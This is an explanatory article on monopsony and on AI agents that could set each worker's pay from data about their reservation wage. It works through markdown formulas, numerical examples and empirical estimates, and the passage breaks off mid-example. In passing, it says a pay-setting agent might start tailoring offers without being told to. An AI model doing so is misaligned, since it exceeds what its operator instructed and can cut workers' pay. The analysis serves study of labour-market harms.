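# AI agents that set pay and the risk of monopsony exploitation

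## What does it mean for an AI agent to set pay, and what is monopsony?

Monopsony is a labour market in which an employer can lower its wage without losing all its workers. Such an employer can pay people less than their work brings in, and how much less depends on how readily they would leave. Most employers can only guess at that, but online platforms now hold detailed records on individual workers, and software can use these to estimate what pay each person would accept. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions, could use such estimates to hire people, bargain with them and set their pay. The concern is that this would give employers more power over wages than they have today.

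### Four ways to set pay

The simplest arrangement is a posted rate. A warehouse advertises $18 an hour, and everyone who takes the job gets that rate. Dynamic pay changes with time, place and demand. A delivery company may offer more on a wet Friday evening than on a dry Tuesday morning, but every courier free at that moment sees the same offer. With individualized pay, two couriers who open the app on the same corner at the same time can see different amounts for the same trip, because the company holds different data about them.

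A company that individualizes pay for thousands of people needs a pay algorithm, which is software that calculates or recommends pay using rules or a model fixed by its operator. A pay-setting agent has more discretion. Its operator gives it a goal, such as filling forty shifts as cheaply as possible, and tools for messaging applicants and making offers. The agent then decides what to offer, to whom, and when to change the offer. It might settle on one rate for everybody or start tailoring offers without being told to. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) reports that one agent of this general kind has managed the staff of a San Francisco shop and fired a worker for lateness.

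Critics call this individualized pay "algorithmic wage discrimination". Kala (2025) describes it as paying individuals different hourly wages for the same task, based on preferences inferred by an algorithm. The closest retail parallel is first-degree price discrimination, where a seller charges each customer according to what that customer is willing to pay. The legal scholar Veena Dubal, in the LPE Project's *The House Always Wins*, distinguishes the practice from older variable pay, such as commissions, because the firm personalizes wages in ways workers cannot see. "Discrimination" here has its economic meaning of different pay for equally productive work. In most discrimination law, the word refers to pay differences linked to a protected trait such as sex or race.

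The law professor Zephyr Teachout (2023), in *Algorithmic Personalized Wages*, sorted the practices into five forms. The examples are mostly from her blog post *Surveillance Wages*:

- Productivity-based adjustments: Amazon tracks where warehouse workers are, and can dock pay for a long break as it happens.
- Bonuses and demerits, often presented as a game: Uber gives drivers individual tasks, with points and levels on the screen.
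- Behavioural wages: an employer buys data showing that an applicant is in debt, and offers less because the applicant has less freedom to move.
- Dynamic wages: a platform pays caregivers different rates at different times of day.
- Experiments: Instacart, a grocery delivery company, went from a flat rate per item to a formula with bonuses, weight and distance, changing it in small steps until workers could no longer work out their own pay.

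These forms raise different problems. The caregivers' rates are dynamic pay, and need not depend on who the caregiver is. Docking pay for a long break may reflect a real difference in output. Behavioural wages are closest to the subject here, because a person's debts affect what pay they will accept but hardly affect what they produce. Teachout had the least information and the fewest examples for this form, and the example she gives is hypothetical. She also assumed that the five techniques in general were not yet the norm.

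An employer can estimate how much power it has over its workers by varying wages at random and recording how employment responds. In *Monopsony Makes it Big*, a survey of the economics of monopsony, Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) describe a human resources manager doing this and note that business schools teach the same exercise for prices.

### From the company town to the ordinary employer

The British economist Joan Robinson introduced the word "monopsony" in print in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933). She credited it to B. L. Hallward, a Cambridge classicist, as Thornton recounts in *Retrospectives* (2004). The Greek means something like a single buyer of fish relish. The economist A. C. Pigou had already used "rate of exploitation" for the gap between what the last worker contributes and what that worker earns, according to Boal and Ransom in *Monopsony in American Labor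 Markets*. Economists still use "exploitation" in this narrow sense, to mean a wage below what the worker brings in, without implying a moral judgment.

The "mono" in "monopsony" called to mind a remote mining town with one employer, and Kline (2025), in *Labor Market Monopsony*, suggests that the name contributed to the theory's cool reception for much of the twentieth century. Even the mining town turned out to be a doubtful example. Boal and Ransom report research on Appalachian coal companies in the early 1900s, which found that a company that cut wages by one percent would have lost at least two percent of its miners within the year and most of them in the long run.

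Robinson's definition does not require a market with only one employer. Robinson (1969), in *Monopsonistic Exploitation of Labour*, a chapter in a later edition of her book, traces exploitation to a supply of labour that is "imperfectly elastic to the unit of control", which in the simplest case is one employer. In her example, all workers are equally efficient, but the employer must keep raising the wage it pays all of them to attract more. It may have to tempt people away from better-paid occupations, cover the cost of moving from distant regions, or overcome a preference for other work.

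Modern economists have widened this idea. Langella and Manning (2021), in *The measure of monopsony*, imagine an employer cutting the wage by one cent. Under perfect competition every worker would leave at once, which plainly does not happen. The two main reasons they give are that finding another job takes time and perhaps money, and that workers care about more than the wage, so one employer is never a perfect substitute for another. Kline also mentions commuting costs and the possibility that workers misjudge what they could earn elsewhere.

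Employer size and concentration are one source of monopsony power among several. A cleaner in a large city might have heard of only five vacancies, even though several hundred firms there hire cleaners. If two of the jobs are more than an hour away by bus and one starts before her children's school opens, she has two employers to choose from, and either could pay a little less than the other and still keep her. Conversely, a very large employer may have little power if its workers see other jobs as close substitutes, as Caldwell and colleagues point out.

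An employer can have monopsony power without using it. For example, a minimum wage may oblige an employer to pay workers everything they bring in. The employer still has the power, because some of its workers would stay after a pay cut, and it could use that power if the law changed.

### The terms and the formula

The marginal revenue product, or MRP, is the extra revenue an employer gets from one more worker or one more hour of work. A reservation wage is the lowest wage at which a given person will take a given job. It depends on the person's outside option, which is their best alternative if they refuse, such as another job, study, or time at home.

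The labour supply elasticity to the firm is the percentage change in one employer's workforce when that employer alone changes its wage by one percent. With an elasticity of 2, an employer that cuts pay by 10 percent loses about 20 percent of its workers. Under perfect competition the elasticity is infinite, and a low elasticity means the employer has much power over wages. Most published estimates lie between 1 and 4. The markdown is the share of a worker's marginal revenue product (MRP) that the worker does not receive, or (MRP − wage) / MRP.

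A short derivation, which follows Kline, ties the markdown to the elasticity. Suppose every worker has the same MRP, and call it p. The employer cannot see anyone's reservation wage, so it offers a single wage w, and N(w) people accept. Its profit is

(p − w) × N(w).

Now let the employer raise the wage slightly. It gains some new workers, at a rate of N′(w) per dollar, and makes p − w on each. It also has to pay the increase to the N(w) people who would have worked for the old wage. Profit is highest where the gain and the cost balance:

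(p − w) × N′(w) = N(w).

The elasticity, written ε, is w × N′(w) / N(w). Substituting it into the balance condition gives p − w = w/ε, so that p = w(1 + ε)/ε. Dividing the first expression by the second leaves

markdown = (p − w)/p = 1/(1 + ε).

At an elasticity of 1, workers therefore get half of what they bring in. The markdown is a fifth at an elasticity of 4 and a tenth at 9, and it approaches zero as the elasticity grows.

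Some studies, including those by Caldwell and colleagues and by Langella and Manning, divide the gap by the wage instead of by MRP, so the formula becomes 1/ε. For the same underlying wage, an elasticity of 4 gives 25 percent on that measure and 20 percent on the one used here.

The formula also assumes that the wage is the employer's only tool and the supply of labour its only constraint. Real employers also have to consider whether badly paid staff will slack off and how people will react when they learn what a colleague earns. The actual markdown can therefore be higher or lower than 1/(1 + ε), so an elasticity measures how much power an employer has but only indirectly indicates what it pays.

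### A worked example

This example is hypothetical, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. One worker is available for each dollar of reservation wage from $10 to $24 an hour. For simplicity, the number of workers can be a fraction, so a wage of $12.50 attracts 2.5 workers. Each worker brings in $24 an hour, which is the marginal revenue product (MRP). If the employer pays everyone the same wage w, it hires w − 10 workers and earns 24 − w an hour on each, for a total of (24 − w)(w − 10) an hour.

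Worker surplus is the wage minus the reservation wage, added up over everyone hired. Reservation wages here are spread evenly between $10 and w, so the average worker gains half of w − 10. Four possible wages give these results:

| Wage | Workers hired | Employer earns | Worker surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $14 | 4 | $40 | $8 | $48 |
| $17 | 7 | $49 | $24.50 | $73.50 |
| $20 | 10 | $40 | $50 | $90 |
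| $24 | 14 | $0 | $98 | $98 |

The employer does best at $17, halfway between the lowest reservation wage and the MRP. It hires seven people and earns $49 an hour, and the workers share a surplus of $24.50.

Counting in whole workers shows why it stops at seven. An eighth would work for $18, which is $6 less than the $24 the worker would bring in. But everyone gets the same wage, so the other seven would each need a dollar more. The payroll would rise from 7 × $17 = $119 to 8 × $18 = $144, an increase of $25 for a worker who adds $24. The seventh worker added $23 to the payroll and was just worth hiring.

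At $17, raising the wage by a dollar adds one worker to the existing seven, so the elasticity is 17 × 1/7, or about 2.43. The formula then gives a predicted markdown of 1/(1 + 17/7) = 7/24, or about 29 percent, which matches the direct calculation, (24 − 17)/24. Under the other convention, which divides the gap by the wage, the markdown is 7/17, or about 41 percent.

Competition among employers would push the wage up to $24. All fourteen people would then work, with a combined surplus of $98, and the employer would earn nothing above its costs. The single employer's wage of $17 leaves workers $73.50 worse off than that. The employer gets $49 of this, and the remaining $24.50 is lost because seven people, with reservation wages between $17 and $24, stay out of jobs in which they would have produced more than they needed to be paid.

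Whether such a loss is real depends on what those seven do instead. Kline shows that markdowns can be fully efficient when they come entirely from the difficulty of finding jobs. If the people who turn down $17 do equally productive work elsewhere, society loses no output, and the low wage only moves money from workers to the employer. If they turn it down because they dislike the job or the commute, but would have accepted $20, a worthwhile match is lost.

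All of this assumes that the employer pays one wage because it cannot tell who would work for $11 and who would hold out for $16. Kline contrasts this case with a full-information benchmark, in which employers see each worker's outside option and tailor wages to it. Robinson wrote in 1933 that such perfect discrimination is "probably rare in buying labor", though she thought imperfect versions were fairly common, in a passage reprinted in Phenomenal World's *Monopsony Power*. Caldwell and colleagues suggest that fairness norms also stop firms from basing pay on the lowest wage each worker would accept. They add that economists once expected the internet to end the difficulty of finding a job, but it did not.

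Data and software most directly affect how much the employer knows about the lowest pay each person would accept, known as their reservation wage. In the example, the employer pays $17, hires seven people and earns $49, while the workers together gain $24.50 over their reservation wages. How do those numbers change when the employer can learn each person's reservation wage?

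## How much power over wages do employers already have?

The $17 wage in the example depends on a made-up supply of workers. In real labour markets, economists have to estimate how many workers an employer would lose by paying less. Caldwell and colleagues gathered 73 studies that do this and took a central estimate from each. The median elasticity is 1.9, which implies a markdown of 34 percent under the formula 1/(1 + ε). An employer facing that elasticity would keep about a third of what its workers bring in if it used all its power. The middle half of the estimates runs from 1.2 to 3.7, which implies markdowns of 45 to 21 percent.

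Estimates from individual studies range much more widely, from markdowns of about 5 percent to more than 90 percent. Some of that spread reflects real differences in workers' job options, such as those between a nurse in a small town and a warehouse worker in a boom. Much of it comes from how researchers measure the elasticity.

### Randomized wage offers

The most direct way to measure employers' power over wages is to offer different wages at random and count how many people accept. Because the offers are random, the people offered more should otherwise resemble the people offered less. Caldwell and colleagues regard a recruitment drive by the Mexican federal government as perhaps the cleanest case. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) studied how the wage offered in that drive affected both the pool of applicants and the share of selected candidates who took the job. Together, the two responses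 gave a labor supply elasticity of 2.15, which implies a markdown of 32 percent.

Few employers agree to wage experiments. Some worry about the paperwork and others about looking unfair. Caldwell and colleagues found only seven experiments, several of them on gig platforms, with a median elasticity of 2.1. Even a well-run experiment can understate how much the wage matters if a branch manager who has to recruit at the lower wage quietly advertises more or accepts weaker candidates. Most experiments are also short, and someone who would leave over a permanent pay cut may put up with a temporary one.

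Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people to choose between hypothetical jobs. Researchers can then vary the wage and the length of the job without competing employers reacting. People may not do what they say they would, although Mas and Pallais (2017) found that survey answers about work arrangements agreed with the results of a field experiment.

### Quits and hires after a wage change

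Economists who cannot run an experiment look for an employer that changed its pay for reasons unrelated to its local labour market. They often measure hires and quits instead of the total workforce. Suppose a firm hires 30 people a year and a tenth of its staff quit each year, so its workforce settles at 30/0.1 = 300. If a 1 percent raise increases hires by 2 percent and reduces the quit rate by 2 percent, the workforce eventually grows by about 4 percent. The elasticity is therefore roughly the percentage rise in hires plus the percentage fall in the quit rate for a 1 percent raise.

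Payroll records show who quit but rarely who considered a job and turned it down. Most researchers therefore measure how strongly quits respond to wages and double the result, assuming that hires respond just as strongly.

Datta (2024), one of the studies in the review, could check whether doubling the quit elasticity gives the right total. "Living wage" rules in parts of London raised pay at one large company between 2010 and 2018 but at almost none of its competitors. The elasticity was 1.6 for quits and about 3 for hires, for a total of 4.6, which implies a markdown of 18 percent. Doubling the quit elasticity would have given 3.2 and a markdown of 24 percent. Caldwell and colleagues are not sure that adding the two elasticities is right, because the figure for hires may include offers that workers rejected.

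Two other studies of wage changes reached opposite extremes. Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs (2010) studied a 1990 law that raised nurses' pay at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, but not at nearby hospitals. Employment hardly changed, and the elasticity was 0.1. Emanuel and Harrington (2025) studied a warehouse company that introduced a $15 minimum wage after the pandemic. Quits fell so sharply that the doubled elasticity was about 17, which implies a markdown of between 5 and 6 percent.

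Factors other than workers' attachment to their employer could explain both results. A hospital with a fixed budget cannot hire more nurses after a raise, so its employment figures would not show how many more were willing to work there. The warehouse raise came when jobs were unusually plentiful. An earlier raise at the same company gave a quit elasticity of 4.8. Doubling that gives a labor supply elasticity of 9.6, which implies a markdown of about 9 percent.

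A related method studies firms that suddenly have more work. Kroft and colleagues (2025) compared construction firms that won government contracts at auction with firms that did not, and measured how much faster the winners' workforce grew than their wages. The elasticity was about 4, which implies a markdown of 20 percent. A firm with more work may also recruit harder or improve its conditions, and the estimate is then too high because it includes workers who came for reasons other than the wage. Kroft and colleagues checked benefits and safety and found no improvement in either. Still, the median elasticity is 3.9 in the nine studies of this type, compared with 1.4 in the sixteen that follow a change in wages.

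### Job applications and factory accounts

Job applications show workers' choices before anyone is hired. Azar and colleagues (2022) used data from CareerBuilder, an American job site, to estimate how applications shift between employers as wages differ. Because a well-paid vacancy may also be a harder job or one at a better-known company, they used wage differences that came from elsewhere, such as what the same firm paid in other cities. They found an elasticity of about 4.8, or a markdown of 17 percent. However, a person may send ten applications in an evening and still refuse most of the jobs, so applications could respond to pay more or less strongly than actual moves do.

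The other method estimates the markdown directly rather than from workers' choices. Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022) used data on what US manufacturing plants bought and produced from 1976 to 2014 to estimate the value of the extra output from one more unit of labour, then compared it with the wage. Caldwell and colleagues report that wages averaged 65 percent of that value, a markdown of 35 percent. The gap narrowed from the late 1970s to the early 2000s and then widened.

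This method covers a whole sector over four decades, which no experiment could do. Its weakness is that nobody observes a worker's marginal product, so researchers have to assume how a plant combines labour, machines and materials, and separate the plant's power over workers from its power over customers. Fernald and colleagues (2026) reviewed such estimates and found many of them sensitive to modelling choices and errors in the data. The 35 percent implies an elasticity of about 1.9, but only if the plants set wages exactly as the formula assumes.

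### What happens when the studies are pooled

In *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, Sokolova and Sorensen (2020) examined how much estimates of employers' power over wages depend on the method. They collected 1,320 estimates from 53 studies, the oldest from 1977. Of these, 1,140 were "direct" estimates, most of which measure how quits respond to pay. Their median elasticity was 1.4, which implies a markdown of 42 percent. The other 180 measure how much more an employer pays when it has more workers. Their median corresponds to an elasticity of about 14 and a markdown of only 7 percent.

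The reverse method can mislead when some workplaces are more pleasant than others. A pleasant workplace attracts plenty of staff at a modest wage, so in the data a large workforce seems to need hardly any extra pay, and supply looks more elastic than it is. Studies with a credible outside cause for the change in employment should suffer less from this problem, and in those studies the gap between the two methods was smaller but did not disappear.

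Another explanation for the gap between the direct and reverse estimates is that employers have less power over people they are trying to hire than over established employees. *Monopsony in Labor Markets* (Sokolova and Sorensen, 2021), the published version of the study, also suggests that labour market institutions may restrain much of employers' power. On that reading, the direct estimates measure the power employers have, and the reverse estimates come closer to measuring how much of it they manage to use.

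Sokolova and Sorensen also found strong signs of publication bias. A negative elasticity would mean that an employer attracts more workers by paying less, so a researcher who gets that result will suspect a mistake and try another specification. A result that is too high by the same amount looks plausible and gets reported. Over many studies, this raises the average and makes labour markets look more competitive than they are. Without such selection, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the precise ones, but the imprecise direct estimates were mostly higher. In one statistical test, negative results were less than a twentieth as likely to be reported as clearly positive ones. Correcting for this bias lowered the mean elasticity to 0.16, which implies a markdown of 86 percent.

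Their other adjustment points the opposite way. They predicted what a study of quits would find if it had a large, recent dataset, no publication bias, many citations and a place in a leading journal. Depending on the statistical model, the predicted elasticity was between 5.7 and 7.2, which implies a markdown of 12 to 15 percent. The main model gave 7.1, with a 95 percent interval from 1.8 to 12.5, which is consistent with markdowns from 7 to 36 percent.

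Part of that high figure comes from counting leading journals as better evidence. Estimates in those journals were 3.55 higher, other things equal. Without that adjustment, the prediction falls from 7.1 to about 3.6, and the markdown rises from 12 to 22 percent. Journal rank may indicate careful work, but it could also reflect what editors found believable.

### Why Mechanical Turk gives such a low number

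Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where "requesters" post small jobs, such as labelling a picture, and workers do them for a few cents each. Workers can move to another requester with a click. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, found that the elasticity of labour supply to a requester was still only about 0.1, which means that a requester who cut pay by 10% would lose about 1% of its labour.

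Their first source was a record of about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017. They measured how long each batch stayed on the site, since attractive work disappears quickly. In the raw data, better-paid batches stayed up longer, probably because the work was harder or there was more of it. They therefore trained a model to predict pay and duration from the task's description, size and time limit, then compared how far each batch's actual pay and duration differed from the predictions. A batch that paid 10 percent more than predicted disappeared only about 0.8 percent sooner.

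They then reanalysed five earlier experiments that had randomized pay, including three that team members had helped run. In two of the five, workers who had just finished a task were offered a randomly set amount to do more of the same work. The larger experiment, in which 5,184 workers tagged pages of an 1850 census, gave an elasticity of 0.05. The smaller, in which 328 workers did a transcription task, gave 0.23.

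The other three experiments tested whether higher pay draws more workers to a task. Researchers posted a simple job that asked people whether they would like to hear about future work. They randomly split those who agreed into groups and offered each group the same new task at a different rate, which the other groups could not see. In one experiment, they offered a task to three groups of 600 workers at 3, 4 and 5 cents, and 357, 351 and 371 workers took it, respectively. In another, workers had to think of uses for a brick. Of the 131 workers offered no pay, 68 did the task, while 52 of the 89 offered 5 cents and 82 of the 118 offered 25 cents accepted. Pooling the three experiments gives an elasticity of 0.06.

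In the formula, an elasticity of 0.1 gives a markdown of 91 percent. A task would have to be worth $1.10 to a requester who pays 10 cents for it. Using a model that combines workers' responses to the first offer and to later ones, Dube and colleagues conclude that workers receive less than 20 percent of the value they produce if requesters fully exploit their power.

That condition is unlikely to hold for every requester. Suppose a requester pays 10 cents for a task worth 20 cents to them. With an elasticity of 0.1, cutting the pay to 5 cents would lose about 7 percent of the workers and raise the profit on each remaining task from 10 cents to 15. To maximize profit, the requester would cut the pay to just under 2 cents. A requester who still pays 10 cents either values the work far more highly or has not looked for the lowest workable rate. A university researcher with a grant and a deadline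 may not care about saving $20. The Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science, has set a minimum wage for such work.

The brick experiment shows another limit. Half the people offered nothing still took part, so curiosity or the wish to be asked again mattered more to them than a few cents. They had already said they wanted more work, too. Their choices show how people respond to small changes in pay for one short task, and it would be a mistake to apply the same elasticity to someone deciding where to work for the next year.

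Dube and colleagues point to differences in taste and the difficulty of comparing tasks as possible explanations for the low number. Workers cannot sort tasks by real hourly pay because nobody knows in advance how long a task will take or whether the requester will approve the result. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) conclude in the published version, *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, that employers may have wage-setting power even in markets that look "thick", with many buyers and sellers.

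### Uber drivers with and without a second app

Uber drivers have more at stake than people tagging pictures, and researchers have varied their pay too. In *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, Caldwell and Oehlsen (2026) used randomized offers that let drivers earn 10 to 50 percent more per trip for one week. They combined these offers with a natural experiment in which some drivers could also work for Lyft, Uber's main American rival, and others could not.

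Access to that one rival nearly doubled the elasticity of drivers' labour supply to Uber, and the implied markdown fell from 68 percent to about 50 percent. In the formula, these markdowns correspond to elasticities of roughly 0.5 and 1. Uber's Houston office hosted the study, and Oehlsen once worked for the company. Caldwell and Oehlsen say that nobody reviewed the paper before release except to check for confidential data.

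The elasticity here measures changes in hours worked, not in the number of workers. Suppose a driver normally spends 20 hours a week on Uber and drives 23 when each trip pays 10 percent more. Without the higher pay, the driver might have spent the three extra hours driving for Lyft or at home. Caldwell and Oehlsen call the shift from Lyft "firm substitution" and the shift from time at home "market hours." Uber gains three hours either way, but if all three come from time at home, the response reflects how much the driver values free time, not whether another employer would pay more.

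The Uber elasticities are not comparable with the 1.9 median for employers in general, because drivers can adjust their hours more freely than most employees. A warehouse worker on a fixed shift cannot respond to a pay cut by working three fewer hours. They can only stay or look for another job, which may take months to find and then last for years. A driver can work more during one good week and rest later, so a temporary raise may increase hours more than a permanent one. It may also increase them less, because signing up with a second app is hardly worth it for a week.

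Researchers have also differed over which response matters for pay. In *Gender Differences in Labor Supply*, an earlier version of the work, Caldwell and Oehlsen (2021) wrote that firm substitution determines markdowns in markets with frictions. The 2026 version calculates the markdown from an elasticity that combines both responses. The review by Caldwell and colleagues, which cites a 2023 version, gives a central elasticity estimate of around 2, which implies a markdown of a third. Markdown estimates from this one research project therefore range from a third to two thirds.

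Women's total driving hours were about twice as responsive to pay as men's, but women were no less willing to switch between firms. The 2021 version concluded that companies have little incentive to pay equally productive women less when jobs have the same location and amenities. The result can change when jobs differ. Sharma (2023) estimated elasticities of 1.2 for women and 2.7 for men in the Brazilian textile industry, which imply markdowns of 45 and 27 percent.

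A ride-hailing company also has to keep its passengers. When it takes a larger commission, drivers earn less per trip and some log off, so passengers wait longer and a few take the bus. An extra hour of driving is therefore worth more to the company than the fares from that hour, because it shortens other passengers' waits. A high commission may still be profitable if passengers tolerate the delay, but nobody can work out the drivers' markdown from the commission alone.

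If pay rose for all drivers, more would log on, each would wait longer between trips, and hourly earnings would rise by less than pay per trip. An experiment that raises pay for only a small share of drivers misses most of this effect.

### Long-run responses and unused power

Workers need time to leave, so the supply of labour to a firm is less elastic in the short run than in the long run. Bassier and Manning (2025) show that the short-run elasticity equals the quit rate multiplied by the long-run elasticity. If 30 percent of a firm's staff quit each year and the long-run elasticity is 5, the elasticity over the first year is 1.5. In the labour market they studied, the short-run elasticity was between 1 and 2, which implies a markdown of 33 to 50 percent. The long-run elasticity was between 4 and 6, which implies a markdown of 14 to 20 percent.

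Many of the low elasticities come from short studies, which is a serious objection to the larger markdowns. An employer that plans to stay in business has to think about next year's staff as well as this week's. For most permanent wages, markdowns of 14 to 20 percent are probably a better guide than 50 percent. A short-run elasticity is more useful for judging a temporary cut, or an employer with little reason to care whether the same people come back.

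National income figures give another reason for caution. If firms with an elasticity of 3 used all their power, workers would receive three quarters of what they bring in. Caldwell and colleagues combine this with estimates of labour's contribution to output and calculate an implied labour share of national income between 47 and 60 percent. The lower end is well below the actual share. They conclude that markdowns from monopsony cannot fully explain how firms set wages.

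Firms may not use all of their power over wages. Many pay the same wage in every city, although workers have more alternatives in some cities than in others. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019) found far more wages at round numbers than careful calculation would produce, including in online labour markets (*Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*). The pattern fits imprecise wage-setting by employers better than a preference for round numbers among workers.

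Under monopsony, such imprecision costs an employer little profit. In the earlier example, the employer earned $49 an hour by paying $17. If it paid $18, it would hire eight people and earn $48, only $1 less, while the workers' surplus would rise from $24.50 to $32. Few managers would notice the difference, but software that did and cut the wage back to $17 would cost the workers $7.50.

Some evidence suggests that a change in who sets pay can lead employers to use power over wages that they had left unused. Acemoglu, He and Le Maire (2025) studied companies in the United States and Denmark that hired managers with business degrees. Wages fell, especially for blue-collar workers, while quits and profits rose and productivity stayed the same. Caldwell and colleagues interpret this as managers using monopsony power that older workplace norms had restrained.

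Sceptics are also right that the number or size of local employers is an unreliable measure of this power. In a simple model where concentration is the only source of power, a firm's elasticity equals the elasticity of the whole market divided by the firm's share of employment. With a market elasticity of 0.5, a firm that employs 1 percent of local workers would face an elasticity of 50 and have a markdown of 2 percent. Typical estimates of the markdown are many times larger, so something else must keep workers from leaving. Caldwell and colleagues think the main source is probably differences between jobs, such as in location and how managers treat people.

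Employer concentration still matters in some labor markets. Hospital mergers that greatly reduced local competition slowed wage growth, particularly where unions were weak. For Uber's drivers, one additional competing app made a large difference.

### The main estimates compared

All markdowns below are shares of marginal revenue product. Each assumes that the employer uses all its power, except the manufacturing figure, which researchers estimated from production data.

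| Estimate | Elasticity | Markdown | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caldwell and colleagues, median of 73 studies | 1.9 | 34% | Substantial power is common across the markets economists have studied |
| Sokolova and Sorensen, median of direct estimates | 1.4 | 42% | Workers respond weakly to one employer's pay, though methods disagree |
| Sokolova and Sorensen, predicted ideal study of quits | 5.7 to 7.2 | 12 to 15% | A cautious figure that depends on what counts as good research |
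| Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, Mexican public jobs | 2.15 | 32% | A clean measure for one recruitment drive |
| Datta, large London employer | 4.6 | 18% | Hires can respond more strongly than quits |
| Emanuel and Harrington, US warehouses | about 17 | 5 to 6% | Power can be small when other jobs are plentiful |
| Azar and colleagues, online applications | 4.8 | 17% | How pay redirects applications between employers |
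| Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein, US manufacturing | 1.9, inferred from markdown | 35% | A sector-wide average, if the production model is right |
| Dube and colleagues, Mechanical Turk | 0.1 | 91% | Small pay changes barely affect who takes a short task |
| Caldwell and Oehlsen, Uber without a rival app | about 0.5, inferred from markdown | 68% | Drivers' short-run hours respond weakly to Uber's pay |
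| Caldwell and Oehlsen, Uber with a rival app | about 1, inferred from markdown | about 50% | One competitor can greatly reduce a platform's power |
| Bassier and Manning, short run | 1 to 2 | 33 to 50% | The room for a temporary pay cut |
| Bassier and Manning, long run | 4 to 6 | 14 to 20% | The room for a lasting pay cut |

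## What changes when each worker can be offered a different wage?

If the employer in the example learns every applicant's reservation wage, it no longer has to raise everyone's pay to attract one more person. It can pay each person the least they will accept, such as $10 for one and $16 for another, and keep hiring until the next person wants more than the $24 an hour they would bring in. Economists call this perfect, or first-degree, wage discrimination. The employer hires fourteen people instead of seven and earns $98 an hour instead of $49. Worker surplus falls from $24.50 to zero because nobody is paid more than their reservation wage.

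### Perfect knowledge

Pay for the seven people who already had jobs falls from $17 to an average of $13.50, while the seven new workers earn $20.50 on average. Average pay across all workers stays at $17 because reservation wages run evenly from $10 to $24, so an inspector who tracked only the average wage would see no change.

The same is true when the employer's knowledge is only partial. Kline describes an employer that sets a maximum wage and pays each person between their reservation wage and that maximum. If pay is always halfway between the two, raising the maximum by a dollar costs the employer only 50 cents for each person it already hires, so it can afford to set the maximum above $17. In the example, it sets a maximum of $19.33, hires 9.3 people and earns $65.33. Worker surplus falls to $21.78, and average pay is still $17. Kline finds that average pay also stays constant for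 one common family of labour supply curves, though this does not hold for all supply curves.

Under perfect discrimination, half of the employer's extra $49 comes out of the pay of the first seven workers, and half comes from the seven new jobs. Hiring is as efficient as it would be under competition, and the total gain is the same $98, but under competition the workers would get all of it. The employer could return the $24.50 to the first seven workers and still be $24.50 better off than under the single wage, but nothing in the model makes it do so. As with the single wage, society's gain from the new jobs depends on what those seven people would otherwise have done.

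### Rough knowledge can help workers

Real employers have clues about reservation wages, such as a previous salary or a history of refused offers. Suppose an employer can learn from a clue only whether someone's reservation wage is above or below $17. The most profitable wage for the lower group is still $17. The best offer for the upper group is $20.50, which half of them accept. Nobody's pay falls, another 3.5 people find work, and worker surplus rises to about $30.60.

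Finer clues undo this gain. With four equal groups, the employer can identify the workers who would accept $13.50 or less, and it cuts their pay from $17 to $13.50. Those workers lose $12.25 in total, while workers in the upper groups gain only about $1.50 in total from better-targeted offers.

| What the employer can tell apart | Wages | Workers hired | Employer earns | Worker surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
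| Nothing | $17 | 7 | $49 | $24.50 |
| Two groups | $17 and $20.50 | 10.5 | $61.25 | $30.63 |
| Three groups | $14.67, $19.33 and $21.67 | 11.7 | $70.78 | $24.50 |
| Four groups | $13.50, $17, $20.50 and $22.25 | 12.25 | $76.56 | $19.91 |
| Fourteen groups | $11 to $23.50 | 13.5 | $91.25 | $6.63 |
| Every individual | $10 to $24 | 14 | $98 | $0 |

Workers gain when the employer uses data to reach people the single wage had left out, but lose when it uses data to distinguish among people it was already hiring.

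In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) worked out how splitting a market can divide the gains between a monopolist and its consumers. The same mathematics applies to an employer and its workers if the employer's margin, $24 minus the wage, takes the place of the price. Workers cannot end up below zero surplus, since they can refuse the job. The employer cannot earn less than it would with a single wage, and the two sides together cannot gain more than efficient hiring produces. Bergemann and colleagues proved that each combination within these three limits can be achieved by some way of splitting the market. In the example, workers could get anything from $0 to $49 while the employer still earned $49.

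Paying different groups of workers different wages can benefit workers. Suppose four people would each bring in $24 for an employer. Three would work for $10 and the fourth wants $17. With a single wage, the employer pays $10, hires three people and earns $42, because paying all four $17 would earn only $28. Now suppose it can set a separate wage for each of two pairs and knows which pair includes the person who wants $17. It offers the other pair $10 each and earns $28. From the pair that includes that person, it earns $14 whether it offers $10 and hires one worker or offers $17 and hires both. If it chooses $17, all four people work, the employer still earns $42, and worker surplus rises from zero to $7.

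This outcome depends on someone arranging the information carefully. One of three people with identical reservation wages gets $17 only because of who else was put in their group. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in an earlier version of the paper, note that people would therefore still have a reason to hide what they would accept, and that a company selling such data for profit would want to sell as much of it as possible. A platform or regulator that controlled what employers could see might choose the helpful split, but an employer with that control would want to see everything.

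The theorem still holds, but Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found an error in a related claim. The original proof lets a seller choose at random between equally profitable prices. Bergemann and colleagues said that a version with one fixed price per segment always exists. Kuwahara gives counterexamples to this claim and a new definition that repairs the problem.

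A regulator would also have to know how reservation wages are spread, and usually it knows little more than their range. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, calculates what is possible in that case. Translated to the example, the result is that a different group of fourteen people, with reservation wages still between $10 and $24, could have a surplus of about $68 while the employer earned the same $49. Nobody in that group would require more than $20.50, and the employer would earn $49 at any wage from $10 to $20.50, so it would gain nothing by cutting pay. None of this involves data about individuals. Workers' surplus can depend more on how their alternatives are spread than on what the employer knows.

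### When more data always hurts

The favourable split at $17 worked because the single wage had attracted nobody from the upper group. But an employer often already hires from every group it can identify. Suppose it can see only where applicants live. There is one local applicant for each dollar of reservation wage from $10 upwards, and one commuter for each dollar from $14 upwards, because the journey costs commuters $4 an hour. The best single wage is $18, which attracts eight locals and four commuters. The employer earns $72, and worker surplus is $40.

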